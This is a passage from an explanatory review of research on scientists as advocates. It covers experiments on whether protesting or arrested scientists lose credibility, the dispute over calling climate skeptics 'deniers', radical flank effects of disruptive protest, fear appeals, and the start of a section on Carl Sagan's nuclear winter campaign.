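In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) tested part of this claim. In October 2024, they gave 2,856 American adults a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that led to arrests. Some versions included an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, who either endorsed the protest or took part in it. Participants then said whether they supported more drilling, how much they supported the activists and whom they trusted. They also decided how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a climate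 organisation.

Fraser's involvement did not increase opposition to drilling, support for the activists or donations, nor did it reduce trust in environmental scientists. Dablander and colleagues measure the strength of their evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For trust in environmental scientists, the hypothesis of no effect predicted the data 38 times better than the alternative, which is very strong evidence.

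The evidence about Fraser's own credibility is much weaker, with the data favoring the hypothesis of no effect by a factor of only 1.85. If anything, people trusted him slightly more when he joined the protest than when he only endorsed it. Participants may have paid him little attention. When they described the article in their own words, only 29% of those who had read about Fraser mentioned a scientist endorsing or joining the protest. Every version of the article also reported what scientists say about limiting global warming, so even the protests without Fraser had some scientific backing.

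Thürmer and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion in research first released as a preprint. In their main experiment, 636 Americans read about two environmental scientists. One organised street protests, urged people to take drastic action, and had recently been arrested for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or natural gas. The other taught students, organised a lecture series and answered questions about climate change.

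| Rating | Arrested activist | Non-activist |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7) | 5.42 | 6.24 |
| Integrity (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.98 |
| Benevolence (1–7) | 5.07 | 6.07 |
| Hypocrisy (1–7) | 2.49 | 1.75 |
| Credibility of findings (0–10) | 6.71 | 8.15 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.52 |
| Reader's intention to act (0–10) | 6.31 | 6.99 |

The activist still scored well above the middle of the scale on every part of credibility. But her perceived expertise fell almost as much as her perceived benevolence, whereas the rude scientists in Tkotz and colleagues' experiment lost little perceived expertise. This may be partly because the expertise ratings included the pair "professional–unprofessional". Someone could consider it unprofessional for a scientist to block a railway without thinking she knows any less about the climate.

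An earlier experiment by Thürmer and colleagues tested milder activism with 491 Americans. Participants rated the competence of a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians at 5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.65 for one who gave interviews and wrote for the public. They also found the activist slightly more hypocritical but agreed with both scientists about equally.

Even this small difference may not be due to the rallies. The activist told readers that his research was "closely aligned to my personal passions and my politics", while the other scientist described himself as a neutral expert. Readers with no objection to rallies could still reasonably have worried that politics had influenced the activist's research. An activist who kept his politics separate from his research might have lost less credibility.

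In the main experiment, the activist lost the most credibility among people who trusted science less, did less for the environment or were more right-wing. Climate warnings often have to persuade these people. Even participants who called themselves activists rated the arrested scientist lower for expertise, at 5.90 against 6.45, although they trusted her field no less.

### Why the experiments disagree

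In their review *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues note that studies of this question often reach different findings. One reason is that experimenters don't all compare activists with the same kind of person. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who endorsed it, so both had taken a side. Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist with a scientist who had done nothing political.

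An experiment by Friedman (2024), from which Thürmer and colleagues borrowed their description of the arrested scientist, shows most clearly why the comparison matters. Friedman found that civil disobedience did not make a scientist less credible than other kinds of public engagement did. His participants rated the arrested scientist's credibility at 6.11 on average, slightly below the 6.71 she received from Thürmer and colleagues' participants. The apparent harm in the newer experiment arose because participants rated the non-activist much higher. A scientist who already campaigns in public may therefore have less to lose from an arrest than one who has stayed out of politics.

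This doesn't explain everything, because Dablander and colleagues did include protests without a scientist when they measured trust in environmental scientists generally. They found no loss of trust, while Thürmer and colleagues found a small one. Participants in Thürmer and colleagues' study read about an activist scientist and a non-activist scientist, one after the other, which probably made the contrast more obvious. The texts were also about the scientists themselves, whereas Fraser was a minor figure in a story about a protest.

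The studies also differed in what people could object to. Advice about garden tiles threatens hardly anyone. A law requiring flu shots takes away a choice and may provoke reactance, while a partisan tweet puts the scientist on the other side from half the audience. A scientist who blocks a train breaks the law and probably violates expectations of how scientists behave. The 39% penalty for strongly Republican scientists does not contradict Kotcher and colleagues' finding that Wilson could call for cuts at coal plants without losing credibility, because Wilson never mentioned a party.

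However, giving policy advice can make a scientist look partisan, and sometimes so can describing the facts. Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, predicted that a scientist would look more conservative when discussing the risks of marijuana and more liberal when discussing climate change. Dablander and colleagues report that merely describing the risks affected a scientist's credibility on some topics, including marijuana, but not on climate change.

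Most of these experiments took place in the United States, where attitudes to science depend heavily on political party. Dablander and colleagues cite research across several countries by Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald (2024), which found that activism increased scientists' credibility in some countries and did not reduce it in any. The risk to scientists' credibility may therefore be lower in other countries than in the American experiments.

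The evidence that advocacy or protest by scientists increases uptake of their warnings is weak. Students in Friedman's experiment saw a climate-related problem as a greater risk when the scientist had engaged in civil disobedience, which supports the idea that an arrest signals urgency. But the students were mostly left-leaning, and Thürmer and colleagues found that people's intentions to act were weaker with an arrested activist than with a non-activist. Neither experiment measured what people later did.

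Thürmer and colleagues suggest that scientists could lose less credibility by protesting as private citizens. This would mean giving up the lab coats and scientific papers that distinguish them from other protesters, and perhaps some of their influence. None of these experiments compared a scientist who protested in a lab coat with one who came as a private citizen, so it isn't clear whether the benefit to their credibility would outweigh any loss of influence.

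## What does calling skeptics deniers achieve?

No published experiment seems to have changed only the word "denier" in a text and measured how readers respond. People who defend or criticise the word therefore rely on evidence about related questions, such as how much denial damages public belief and how conservatives react when their political opponents talk about climate change. That evidence supports answering false claims, but gives little reason to think the label itself helps.

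### How the word spread

In the Australian press, "greenhouse sceptic" was among the first labels for critics of mainstream climate science. "Denier" became common later. In *Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse*, published by the Breakthrough Institute in 2012, the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet writes that the word's origin is hard to trace. He suspects that advocates and journalists used it first, scholars with a similar outlook adopted it, and advocates and journalists then defended it as an established academic term. When Nisbet criticised the word in a 2008 radio interview, people were still arguing about whether to use it, but by 2012 he found such an argument hard to imagine.

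Many people called deniers take the word as an allusion to "Holocaust denier", a comparison that would imply they are bigoted as well as wrong. Some writers made the comparison openly, including the American columnist Ellen Goodman, who wrote in the Boston Globe in 2007 that global warming deniers were "on a par with Holocaust deniers".

The word also has an ordinary psychological meaning, as when a patient is "in denial" about a diagnosis. A blogger for the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2015) understood it this way and doubted that most people think of the Holocaust when they hear it. Chris Rapley, a climate scientist at University College London, thinks the people called deniers have successfully promoted the association and so turned the word into an insult, as he said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to changes to guardian style guide* (2019). Even if he is right about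 who promoted it, anyone who uses the word now has to consider that listeners may make the association.

### What news organisations decided

Physics Today's *Associated Press stops using climate "skeptic" and "denier"* (2015) reports that dozens of scientists and science advocates published an open letter in December 2014 criticising journalists for using "skepticism" and "denial" interchangeably. doc.surf's *Climate change denial* quotes the letter's distinction between skepticism, which science depends on, and the rejection of ideas without objective consideration. The signatories accepted that some self-described skeptics are not deniers, but thought that virtually all deniers call themselves skeptics. Bastasch's *Call Them Global Warming Skeptics Deniers Doubters* (2015) reports that a campaign group, ClimateTruth.org, also petitioned the Associated Press to have its reporters use "denier".

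AP's style guide influences many American newsrooms. In September 2015, its editors told journalists to avoid both "skeptic" and "denier" and write "climate change doubters" or "those who reject mainstream climate science". Colford's *An addition to AP Stylebook entry on global warming* gave their reasons. People who debunk pseudoscience had complained that others had wrongly taken the name "skeptic", while people who reject climate science had complained that "denier" evoked Holocaust denial. The editors accepted both complaints. Seth Borenstein, an AP science writer who advised them, defended the rule as a matter of precision and fairness, according to a lesson plan from the Center for News Literacy.

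The compromise pleased few of the people who had asked for a change. Media Matters' *Experts Criticize Associated Press For Disavowing Term “Climate Change Denier”* (2015) collected complaints from scientists and journalists that "doubters" gave undeserved legitimacy to people who refuse to acknowledge the scientific consensus. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American group that defends the teaching of evolution and climate science, mocked the rule in *When Is a Denier not a Denier?* by listing it among invented ones, such as a ban on "global warming" to spare the feelings of flat-earthers. Climate reporters still disagreed about whether to follow the rule a week after the announcement, according to Inside Climate News' *AP Styles ‘Deniers’ into ‘Doubters,’ Creating Newsroom Skeptics*.

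Other newspapers moved toward "denier". The New York Times had no fixed policy in 2015, but its public editor said it was increasingly using the term for people who challenge established science. In 2019, The Guardian told its journalists to replace "climate sceptic" with "climate science denier" or "climate denier", citing a dictionary definition of a sceptic as someone who seeks the truth. Zeldin-O'Neill's *'It's a crisis, not a change'* lists this rule along with five other changes.

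By April 2024, AP was recommending that journalists describe a person's specific view. *'AVOID FALSE BALANCE'* (O'Neil, 2024), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, quotes one of AP's suggestions: "people who disagree with the severity of climate change projected by scientists". This is much longer than "deniers", but it tells readers what these people think.

### The case for the word

Some people who reject climate science do not argue like honest doubters. In 2009, the public health researchers Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee described denialism as the use of rhetoric to create the appearance of a debate where there is none. Building on earlier work by Mark and Chris Hoofnagle, they listed five techniques:

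- Alleging a conspiracy, for example by claiming that thousands of climate scientists have agreed to fake their results.
- Relying on fake experts, who have impressive titles but little expertise in the subject.
- Cherry-picking, such as measuring warming from 1998, an unusually hot year, to suggest that it has stopped.
- Demanding the impossible, such as perfect forecasts before any government acts.
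- Misrepresenting the science or using logical fallacies, such as arguing that humans can't be changing the climate now because it changed naturally in the past.

Organised doubt about climate change is also well documented. The Social Science Research Council's literature review, *Climate Change Denial & Skepticism* (2022), traces it to the energy industry and conservative organisations in the mid-20th century. Businesses and foundations that feared regulation supported think tanks that spoke for them. Boykoff's *Climate change countermovements and adaptive strategies* (2023) reports that the Heartland Institute, a think tank that questions climate science, has received money from groups linked to carbon-based industry. A reporter who calls such an organisation "skeptical" may lead readers to think it is weighing the evidence with an open mind.

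People who call themselves scientific skeptics particularly resent the use of "skeptic" for people who reject the scientific consensus on climate change. Most scientific skeptics accept that consensus, as The NESS's *Denier vs Skeptic* (2015) points out. An article in The Conversation, *Climate sceptic or climate denier*, similarly argues that sceptics need to earn the name.

These are good arguments that "denier" is sometimes accurate and "skeptic" sometimes misleading, but they don't show that an accurate label persuades anyone. Mark Maslin, a climatologist who welcomed The Guardian's change, told the Science Media Centre that correct terms would help everyone understand the challenge, but he offered no evidence that "denier" would.

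### The case against it

The label "denier" can cover people who believe very different things, such as a paid lobbyist, a voter who believed the lobbyist and a physicist with an unusual view about clouds. Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, objected to The Guardian's rule because some British skeptics expect warming to be "lukewarm" but do not deny that it is happening. Climate models give a range of outcomes, and Palmer says that warming would not be catastrophic if clouds strongly counteracted it. He considers it just as unscientific to say that warming "will" be catastrophic as to say that it will be lukewarm.

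The word "deniers" started a quarrel in 2012, when the journal Nature Climate Change published a paper entitled "Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers". The paper found that skeptics were more willing to act if they thought the action would make people more considerate or bring economic and technological progress. Kloor (2012), in *When a Science Journal Uses Loaded Language*, compared the title to "Promoting a healthy diet for fatsos". Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the British Met Office, said that the word was needlessly inflammatory and distracted people. A skeptical blogger found it hilarious that researchers trying to win people over had insulted them in the title. The quarrel shows how a label can distract from a finding, though the people involved were already following the climate dispute closely.

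Campaigners have also accused allies of denial. In 2015, James Hansen, who had given early congressional testimony about the dangers of climate change, and three other prominent climate scientists urged negotiators at the Paris climate conference to embrace nuclear power. The historian Naomi Oreskes then wrote in The Guardian that the claim that renewable energy could not meet the world's needs was a new form of denial, and that some climate scientists supported it. The Breakthrough Institute also favours nuclear power, and its *Demons Under Every Rock* complains that a reporter later made the same accusation against the author and his colleagues.

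Nisbet describes similar treatment of Joe Nocera, a New York Times columnist who accepted climate science but supported an oil pipeline. The blogger Joe Romm called him one of the "climate ignorati" and later questioned whether he really thought climate change was a serious threat. People who accept the warning have less reason to join the campaign if they can lose their standing by disagreeing about remedies.

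Labels may also divide people into camps. Howarth and Sharman (2015) reviewed the research on such terms in *Labeling opinions in the climate debate* and concluded that words like "skeptic" and "alarmist" both reflect and contribute to the debate's antagonism. Their article in The Conversation, *Deniers vs alarmists*, mentions people who want to call anyone who says "denier" a "global warming Nazi". Pearce (2013) explains in *Are they really climate deniers?* that labels separate "us" from "them". A skeptic labeled as one of "them" may then feel that changing his mind would betray his friends.

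A 2026 exchange shows how labeling an opponent can change the subject. A manager at the consultancy KPMG told Robert Bradley, a free-market energy blogger, that "climate denial" tends to find more receptive audiences on platforms other than LinkedIn. Bradley (2026) replied that he was a professional and "not a 'climate denier'", and accused the manager of avoiding his arguments. The two men were unlikely to persuade each other, and onlookers learned little about the climate from this part of the exchange.

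Nisbet worries most about such onlookers. He quotes John Besley, Yuan's co-author on the experiments about GM food, who argued that the person under attack doesn't care about the insult and may use it to portray scientists as uncaring. Besley thought onlookers were likely to withdraw support from whichever side looks ideological. Nisbet and Besley present this effect as likely rather than measured. Boykoff, who studied the Heartland Institute, also warns against the label, but he told an interviewer that words such as "denier" and "warmist" can help each side rally its own supporters.

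### What researchers have measured

The "war on science" experiment comes fairly close to testing a hostile label. The researchers, who describe it in The Conversation, assigned 1,024 American adults to read either an article about baseball or one of three versions of a blog post about the Trump administration. The original post accused the administration of lying and waging a "war on science". The second version kept the accusation of lying but replaced "war on science" with "challenge for science". The third was gentler and used the word "neglect".

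Liberals who found the "war" version aggressive rated scientists as slightly more credible, while conservatives who found it aggressive rated them as slightly less credible. The researchers assigned the articles at random but could not control how aggressive each reader found them. Conservatives who already distrusted scientists may have been quicker to see aggression, rather than losing trust because of it.

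The researchers expect such effects to build up as people see more articles of this kind. Yet when they wrote, average confidence in scientists had been stable since the late 1970s, with fewer than one in ten Americans saying they had "hardly any". Opposite changes among liberals and conservatives could cancel out in that average, but it shows no sign of a general collapse in trust.

Denial itself can do measurable damage. McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, gave each of 1,591 American adults one of ten invented news articles. Most argued at length that tackling climate change would benefit the economy, national security, public health or God's creation. Five also ended with a 142-word passage summarising common claims against climate science.

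That short passage lowered belief in human-caused climate change, trust in the science and support for cutting emissions. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that belief fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale among extremely conservative readers and about 0.3 points among moderates, but did not fall among extremely liberal readers.

The positive arguments, each about 300 words long, achieved much less. People who read the economic argument were more convinced that cutting emissions would help the economy, by 1.16 points without the denial passage and 0.83 with it. They also supported emissions cuts more strongly. But none of the four arguments made people more likely to believe in climate change or accept the science. The denial passage always came last, which gave it an advantage, and nobody answered it. So the experiment gives scientists a reason to respond to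 denial, but cannot show whether they should call anyone a denier when they do.

A response can fail because of who gives it. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, investigated why Republicans have become much more skeptical about climate change since the 1990s. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage from 1986 to 2014. Messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with later changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. They also ran a survey experiment with almost 3,000 Americans to test whether such messages cause skepticism. They conclude from the polls and the experiment that Republicans reacted against what Democratic leaders said.

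This kind of backlash doesn't require an insult, because even a Democratic senator who politely endorses climate science is telling Republicans which side her party is on. If she calls her opponents deniers and they become more skeptical, the label may have contributed nothing. Campaigners who drop the label but keep the same politicians as messengers may therefore see little improvement.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, also attributes much of conservatives' skepticism to what political leaders say. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their skepticism about climate change, but had no influence on their rejection of evolution. Conservatives could be following their own leaders, reacting against the other side's, or both. Either way, politicians probably matter more than the words scientists use.

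### How to test the word itself

Yuan's vaccination column mixed the label "deniers" with insults. A proper test would change only the label. Some readers would see "deniers", others "skeptics" or "doubters", and others a description of what the people believe.

Small changes in wording can affect how people respond. The British Psychological Society describes a 2011 study by Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz in which 75.0% of Americans said they believed in "climate change" but only 67.7% believed in "global warming". Among Republicans, the figures were 60.2% and 44.0%. An experimenter could just as easily vary whether doubters are called "skeptics" or "deniers".

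The test would also have to vary the target, because readers may accept the label for an oil company's lobbyist but resent it for a worried farmer. Varying the speaker's party would help separate the effect of the word from the backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe. Experimenters should measure belief in climate change, support for policies, and the credibility of both speaker and target, since the label might damage both. They could also ask readers whether the word made them think of the Holocaust.

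Such an experiment would need almost 1,600 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in opinion as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, and still more to find out whether conservatives and liberals react differently. A planned or completed trial of 20 messages about climate scientists could serve as a model. Its *Questionnaire* sets quotas for age, gender and race and records several answers on scales from 0 to 100, so researchers could add versions of a message that differ in one word.

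### Exposing a technique without labelling a person

Scientists can respond to organised doubt without deciding what an opponent is thinking. For *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) ran six experiments, mostly on vaccination, with a total of 1,773 people. Participants encountered a speaker who rejected the science. Depending on the version, an advocate for science answered with facts about the topic, exposed the speaker's technique, did both, or didn't respond.

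Schmid and Betsch found that leaving the speaker unanswered did the most harm to people's attitudes and intentions. Correcting the facts reduced the damage, and so did exposing the speaker's technique. For example, if a speaker demands vaccines that are completely safe, an advocate can explain that no medicine meets this standard. Doing both worked no better than doing one. The researchers found no sign that answering backfired, even among American conservatives. They did not test whether calling the speaker a denier would have made an answer more or less effective.

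An audience can check a charge about a skeptic's technique. If an advocate says "He started his graph in 1998, so look at the earlier years", they know what to look for, and the charge applies whether the skeptic is dishonest or merely copied a bad graph. If the advocate says "He is a denier", they have to trust a judgement about his motives, which even people who know him may find hard to make. Where there is evidence about motives, such as payments from an oil company, the advocate can report it. A specific charge of this kind worked in Barnes and colleagues' experiment.

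Betts, who disliked the journal's title in 2012, drew a similar distinction when The Guardian changed its rule. He was more comfortable saying that people are "in denial", because this labels what they do rather than who they are. But the phrase still makes a claim about psychology, and a skeptic may find it condescending. Honest people, including people who warn about climate change, also cherry-pick and commit fallacies, so catching someone doing this shows that their argument is bad but does not by itself show that they are a denier.

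## When do confrontation and alarm help a cause?

The best evidence that confrontation helps comes from research on protest movements rather than on individual scientists. Protesters who block roads or damage property usually become unpopular, but they draw attention to their issue and can make calmer campaigners look more reasonable. Frightening messages can also persuade people, especially when they explain what to do about the danger.

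### How radicals can help moderates

Suppose a residents' group asks a town council to ban cars from the street outside a school, and many people think this is extreme. Then another group starts letting down car tyres. Most people dislike the second group, but the residents' group now seems moderate by comparison and gains support. This is a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative if the residents' group loses support because people decide that everyone who wants the ban is a vandal.

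The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea in a 1984 study of donations to American civil rights organisations. According to Social Change Lab, a London group that researches protest, he argued that the presence of more radical black organisations led white donors to give more to moderate ones, such as the NAACP. But donation records cannot show what caused the increase. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out that radicals may adopt extreme tactics because a moderate group is already winning the public's attention.

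They therefore ran two experiments. In one, 1,656 Americans read about a climate group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it organised peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that its activists had damaged fossil fuel companies' property and thrown stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of another group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully. People who had read about the stone-throwing rated their support for Global Warming Warning at 73.2 out of 100, compared with 69.3 among those who had read about the marches. They also thought its tactics less radical and were more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions.

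In a similar experiment on animal rights, with 1,116 people, support for a radical group was 2.99 out of 7 when it blocked traffic and poured animal blood on the streets, compared with 3.94 when it was peaceful. Support for a separate, moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25, so the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. The radical tactics did not reduce support for the wider cause in either experiment, and the benefit to moderates did not depend on which party people supported.

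Global Warming Warning gained nothing when the radical group demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year instead of a gradual phase-out over 15 years. This is a reason to doubt that a scientist can make colleagues look moderate just by stating an extreme position.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive effect, because people read about the two groups one after the other. In real politics, a movement's opponents may also convince the public that its radicals and moderates are the same people. Other experiments have had mixed results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found in *The Radical Flank* that radicals increased support for moderates in a British dispute over sustainable catering at a university, but in an American campaign against fracking, the only effect was that the radicals themselves lost support. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the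 Climate Movement*, a much larger experiment with 8,001 French people, found no benefit to a moderate climate group.

### The M25 blockade

In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which knew about the plan in advance, surveyed 1,741 British adults just before the blockade and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Ostarek and colleagues published the research in 2024.

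Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. James Ozden, one of the researchers, compared this to "a good-cop, bad-cop approach" in an interview with Grist.

The blockade overlapped with COP27, a United Nations climate conference. The researchers attribute a general rise in support for climate policies during those two weeks to news of the conference, and accept that this news could also explain the overall rise in support for Friends of the Earth. But they think the blockade had its own effect, because people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became more supportive of Friends of the Earth but not of climate policies in general. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because someone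 who started following climate news that week could have heard more about both organisations without their view of one affecting their view of the other. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast.

The blockade may also have polarised people slightly. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with lower support for climate policies among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who identified strongly with it. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall awareness, but when they looked only at changes during the campaign, it could have been due to chance.

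### The activist's dilemma

Two of the researchers who found that radicals can help moderates had earlier found that extreme protests harm a movement. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. The experiments had 3,399 participants, according to Psyciencia. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways, vandalised property or took other extreme action. They considered such actions immoral, felt less emotionally connected to the movement and identified with it less.

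Extreme protest tactics can reduce popular support for a movement, but they can also attract publicity and put pressure on institutions. An earlier version of the research on this dilemma, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property, so combative advocates may face the dilemma too.

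These findings are compatible with a radical flank effect. People who know of two separate groups can reject one and prefer the other, while those who read only that "climate activists" have blocked a road are likely to judge the whole movement by the blockade.

Disruption can attract attention. When two Just Stop Oil protesters threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in 2022, they generated more media mentions of climate than the floods that drove 33 million people in Pakistan from their homes, according to Energy Monitor. In an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt showed people news reports about a motorway blockade in Denmark or an interrupted snooker match in Britain. Those who read a report were 10 to 19 percent more likely than those who read none to name climate change as a major issue.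 But people who read about the Danish blockade, which was meant to stop the construction of new motorways, became more supportive of building them. Their general concern about climate change did not change.

In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt and a collaborator then used a broader sample of protests. They compared 2,573 people who each read one of 100 randomly chosen real British news articles with 649 who read none. In the preliminary results, reading an article raised the share who named the environment as one of the country's top problems by 13 percentage points, from 13%. Support for three environmental policies, such as ending sales of new petrol cars by 2035, rose by 3 points from 47%. The share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 points from 54%.

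Researchers disagree about how these protests affect support for climate policy. In the French experiment, people became less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and support fell further as the protests became more extreme. Joly, however, found that people disliked mass obstruction by climate activists but did not become significantly less supportive of their goals. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme protests alienated people from the activists but not from the broader cause. There is therefore much stronger evidence that such protests reduce sympathy for the protesters than that they reduce support for climate policy.

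### Frightening messages

An advocate can frighten an audience without attacking or inconveniencing anyone. Most research on frightening messages is about health campaigns, which often describe a danger, such as lung cancer, and then recommend a way to avoid it. Researchers call these messages fear appeals.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. The experiments dated from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). More frightening messages had a small but reliable effect, moving people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour an average of 0.29 standard deviations closer to what the message recommended.

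Frightening messages seem to work much better when they also tell people what they can do. The average effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could follow the advice or that it would work, and 0.21 when it did neither. A leaflet about tetanus, for example, might explain that a vaccine prevents the disease and where to get it. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises a well-known theory that people who feel threatened try to control the danger if they feel capable, but if they feel helpless, they try to control their fear instead, perhaps by avoiding or rejecting the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results only partly support this, since frightening messages still had some benefit without any reassurance. The gap between the two averages also comes from comparing different experiments, so the reassurance may not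 account for all of it.

Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than something they have to keep doing, such as exercising (0.21).

Emphasizing the worst case may add little to a message that is already frightening. In the 21 groups of participants that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The estimated difference was −0.05, with a plausible range of −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

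Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes reviews that concluded that fear changes behaviour only in the rare circumstances when people feel both at risk and able to protect themselves. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart about tetanus persuaded no more people to get vaccinated than a flipchart without the fear appeal.

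### Doom and gloom about the climate

Fear might work less well in warnings about climate change than in warnings about lung cancer, because smokers can stop smoking but no individual can stop climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed another reason for caution. They argued that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that people may protect this belief by deciding the warning is exaggerated.

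The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In one, 97 Berkeley students read an article that began with facts about global warming and ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. The apocalyptic ending made students more skeptical, particularly those who believed most strongly that the world is just. In the other, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences that suggested either that justice prevails or that it doesn't, then watched a video that showed children in danger from global warming. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that volunteers whose sentences suggested that justice prevails were 29% more skeptical than the others and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

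These experiments are small and do not isolate the effect of fear. The endings the students read differed both in how frightening they were and in whether they offered solutions. The volunteers all watched the same alarming video, so their results show which beliefs made people resist it, but not whether a calmer video would have done better.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) provides much stronger evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Participants could also search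 lists of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight.

The gloomy messages increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. They even made people who doubted climate change more willing to share. But they reduced the number of trees people earned, and they lowered support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was initially low or moderate. Having people write a letter to a child who would read it in the future increased policy support the most, by 2.6%.

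Gloomy interventions may have reduced tree planting simply by taking up participants' time. The interventions that reduced planting were also the longest, and people who had already spent several minutes on one may have wanted to finish the survey. But some still reduced planting after the researchers adjusted for time. The researchers suggest that people who have just read about a huge danger may feel that planting a tree is futile. This would fit research on health campaigns, in which fear worked better alongside advice that people believed they could follow.

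### What a campaign needs

A single protest can harm the protesters' reputation, help moderates and make an issue more prominent, because people judge the protesters, the moderates and the importance of the issue separately. A driver who reads about a blocked motorway may be furious with the activists and start to prefer an organisation that only publishes reports. If a pollster then asks her about the country's biggest problems, she may mention climate change because it is on her mind.

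Prominence helps most when the public already supports a policy and politicians are neglecting it. In Vlasceanu and colleagues' data, support for climate policies averaged 72.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, so campaigners in many countries may gain more from making climate change an urgent political issue than from persuading more people to believe in it. If most voters oppose a policy, making it prominent may just remind politicians that it is unpopular. Campaigns to change individual behaviour, such as vaccination campaigns, depend more on trust and clear advice.

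A radical flank helps only if there are moderates who can use the extra support, for instance to negotiate with ministers, and who are easy to distinguish from the radicals. A scientist who insults skeptics might make her politer colleagues look more reasonable, but if the public sees scientists as a single group, they might all look worse. None of the experiments on radical flanks tested this.

Young and Thomas-Walters (2024), in *What the climate movement's debate about disruption gets wrong*, argue that whether a protest tactic disrupts decision-makers matters more for policy than its effect on public opinion. After Extinction Rebellion blocked the A12 motorway in the Netherlands in September 2023, the Dutch parliament moved towards phasing out fossil fuel subsidies. Energy Monitor describes this as a rare case of such tactics directly influencing a government. Just Stop Oil announced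 in 2025 that it was ending its campaign because it had achieved its demand for an end to new British oil and gas licences. By then, Grist reports, dozens of its protesters had faced jail.

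## Did Carl Sagan's campaign help or hurt the warning of nuclear winter?

In 1983, the American astronomer Carl Sagan warned that smoke from a nuclear war could make the planet cold and dark, and might cause human extinction. His campaign quickly made "nuclear winter" famous, and leaders in Washington and Moscow took the idea seriously. But it had little effect on American policy, and his most extreme claims went beyond the evidence. When scientists revised those claims, the whole danger became easier to dismiss. Sagan seldom insulted anyone, and much of the combativeness came from his opponents, so his campaign is better evidence about the effects of emphasizing worst cases than about combative advocacy.

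### How smoke could cause a winter

Nuclear explosions over cities would start enormous fires. Soot from the fires would absorb sunlight, warm the air around it and rise. Rain would soon wash out the soot that stayed in the lower atmosphere, but Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that soot above the weather would take years to come down. Until then, the ground would be darker and colder, and harvests could fail even in countries that were not bombed.

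The atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks noticed the importance of smoke in 1982, while studying what a nuclear war would do to the ozone layer. Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then calculated how far temperatures would fall. Their paper is known as TTAPS, after their initials.

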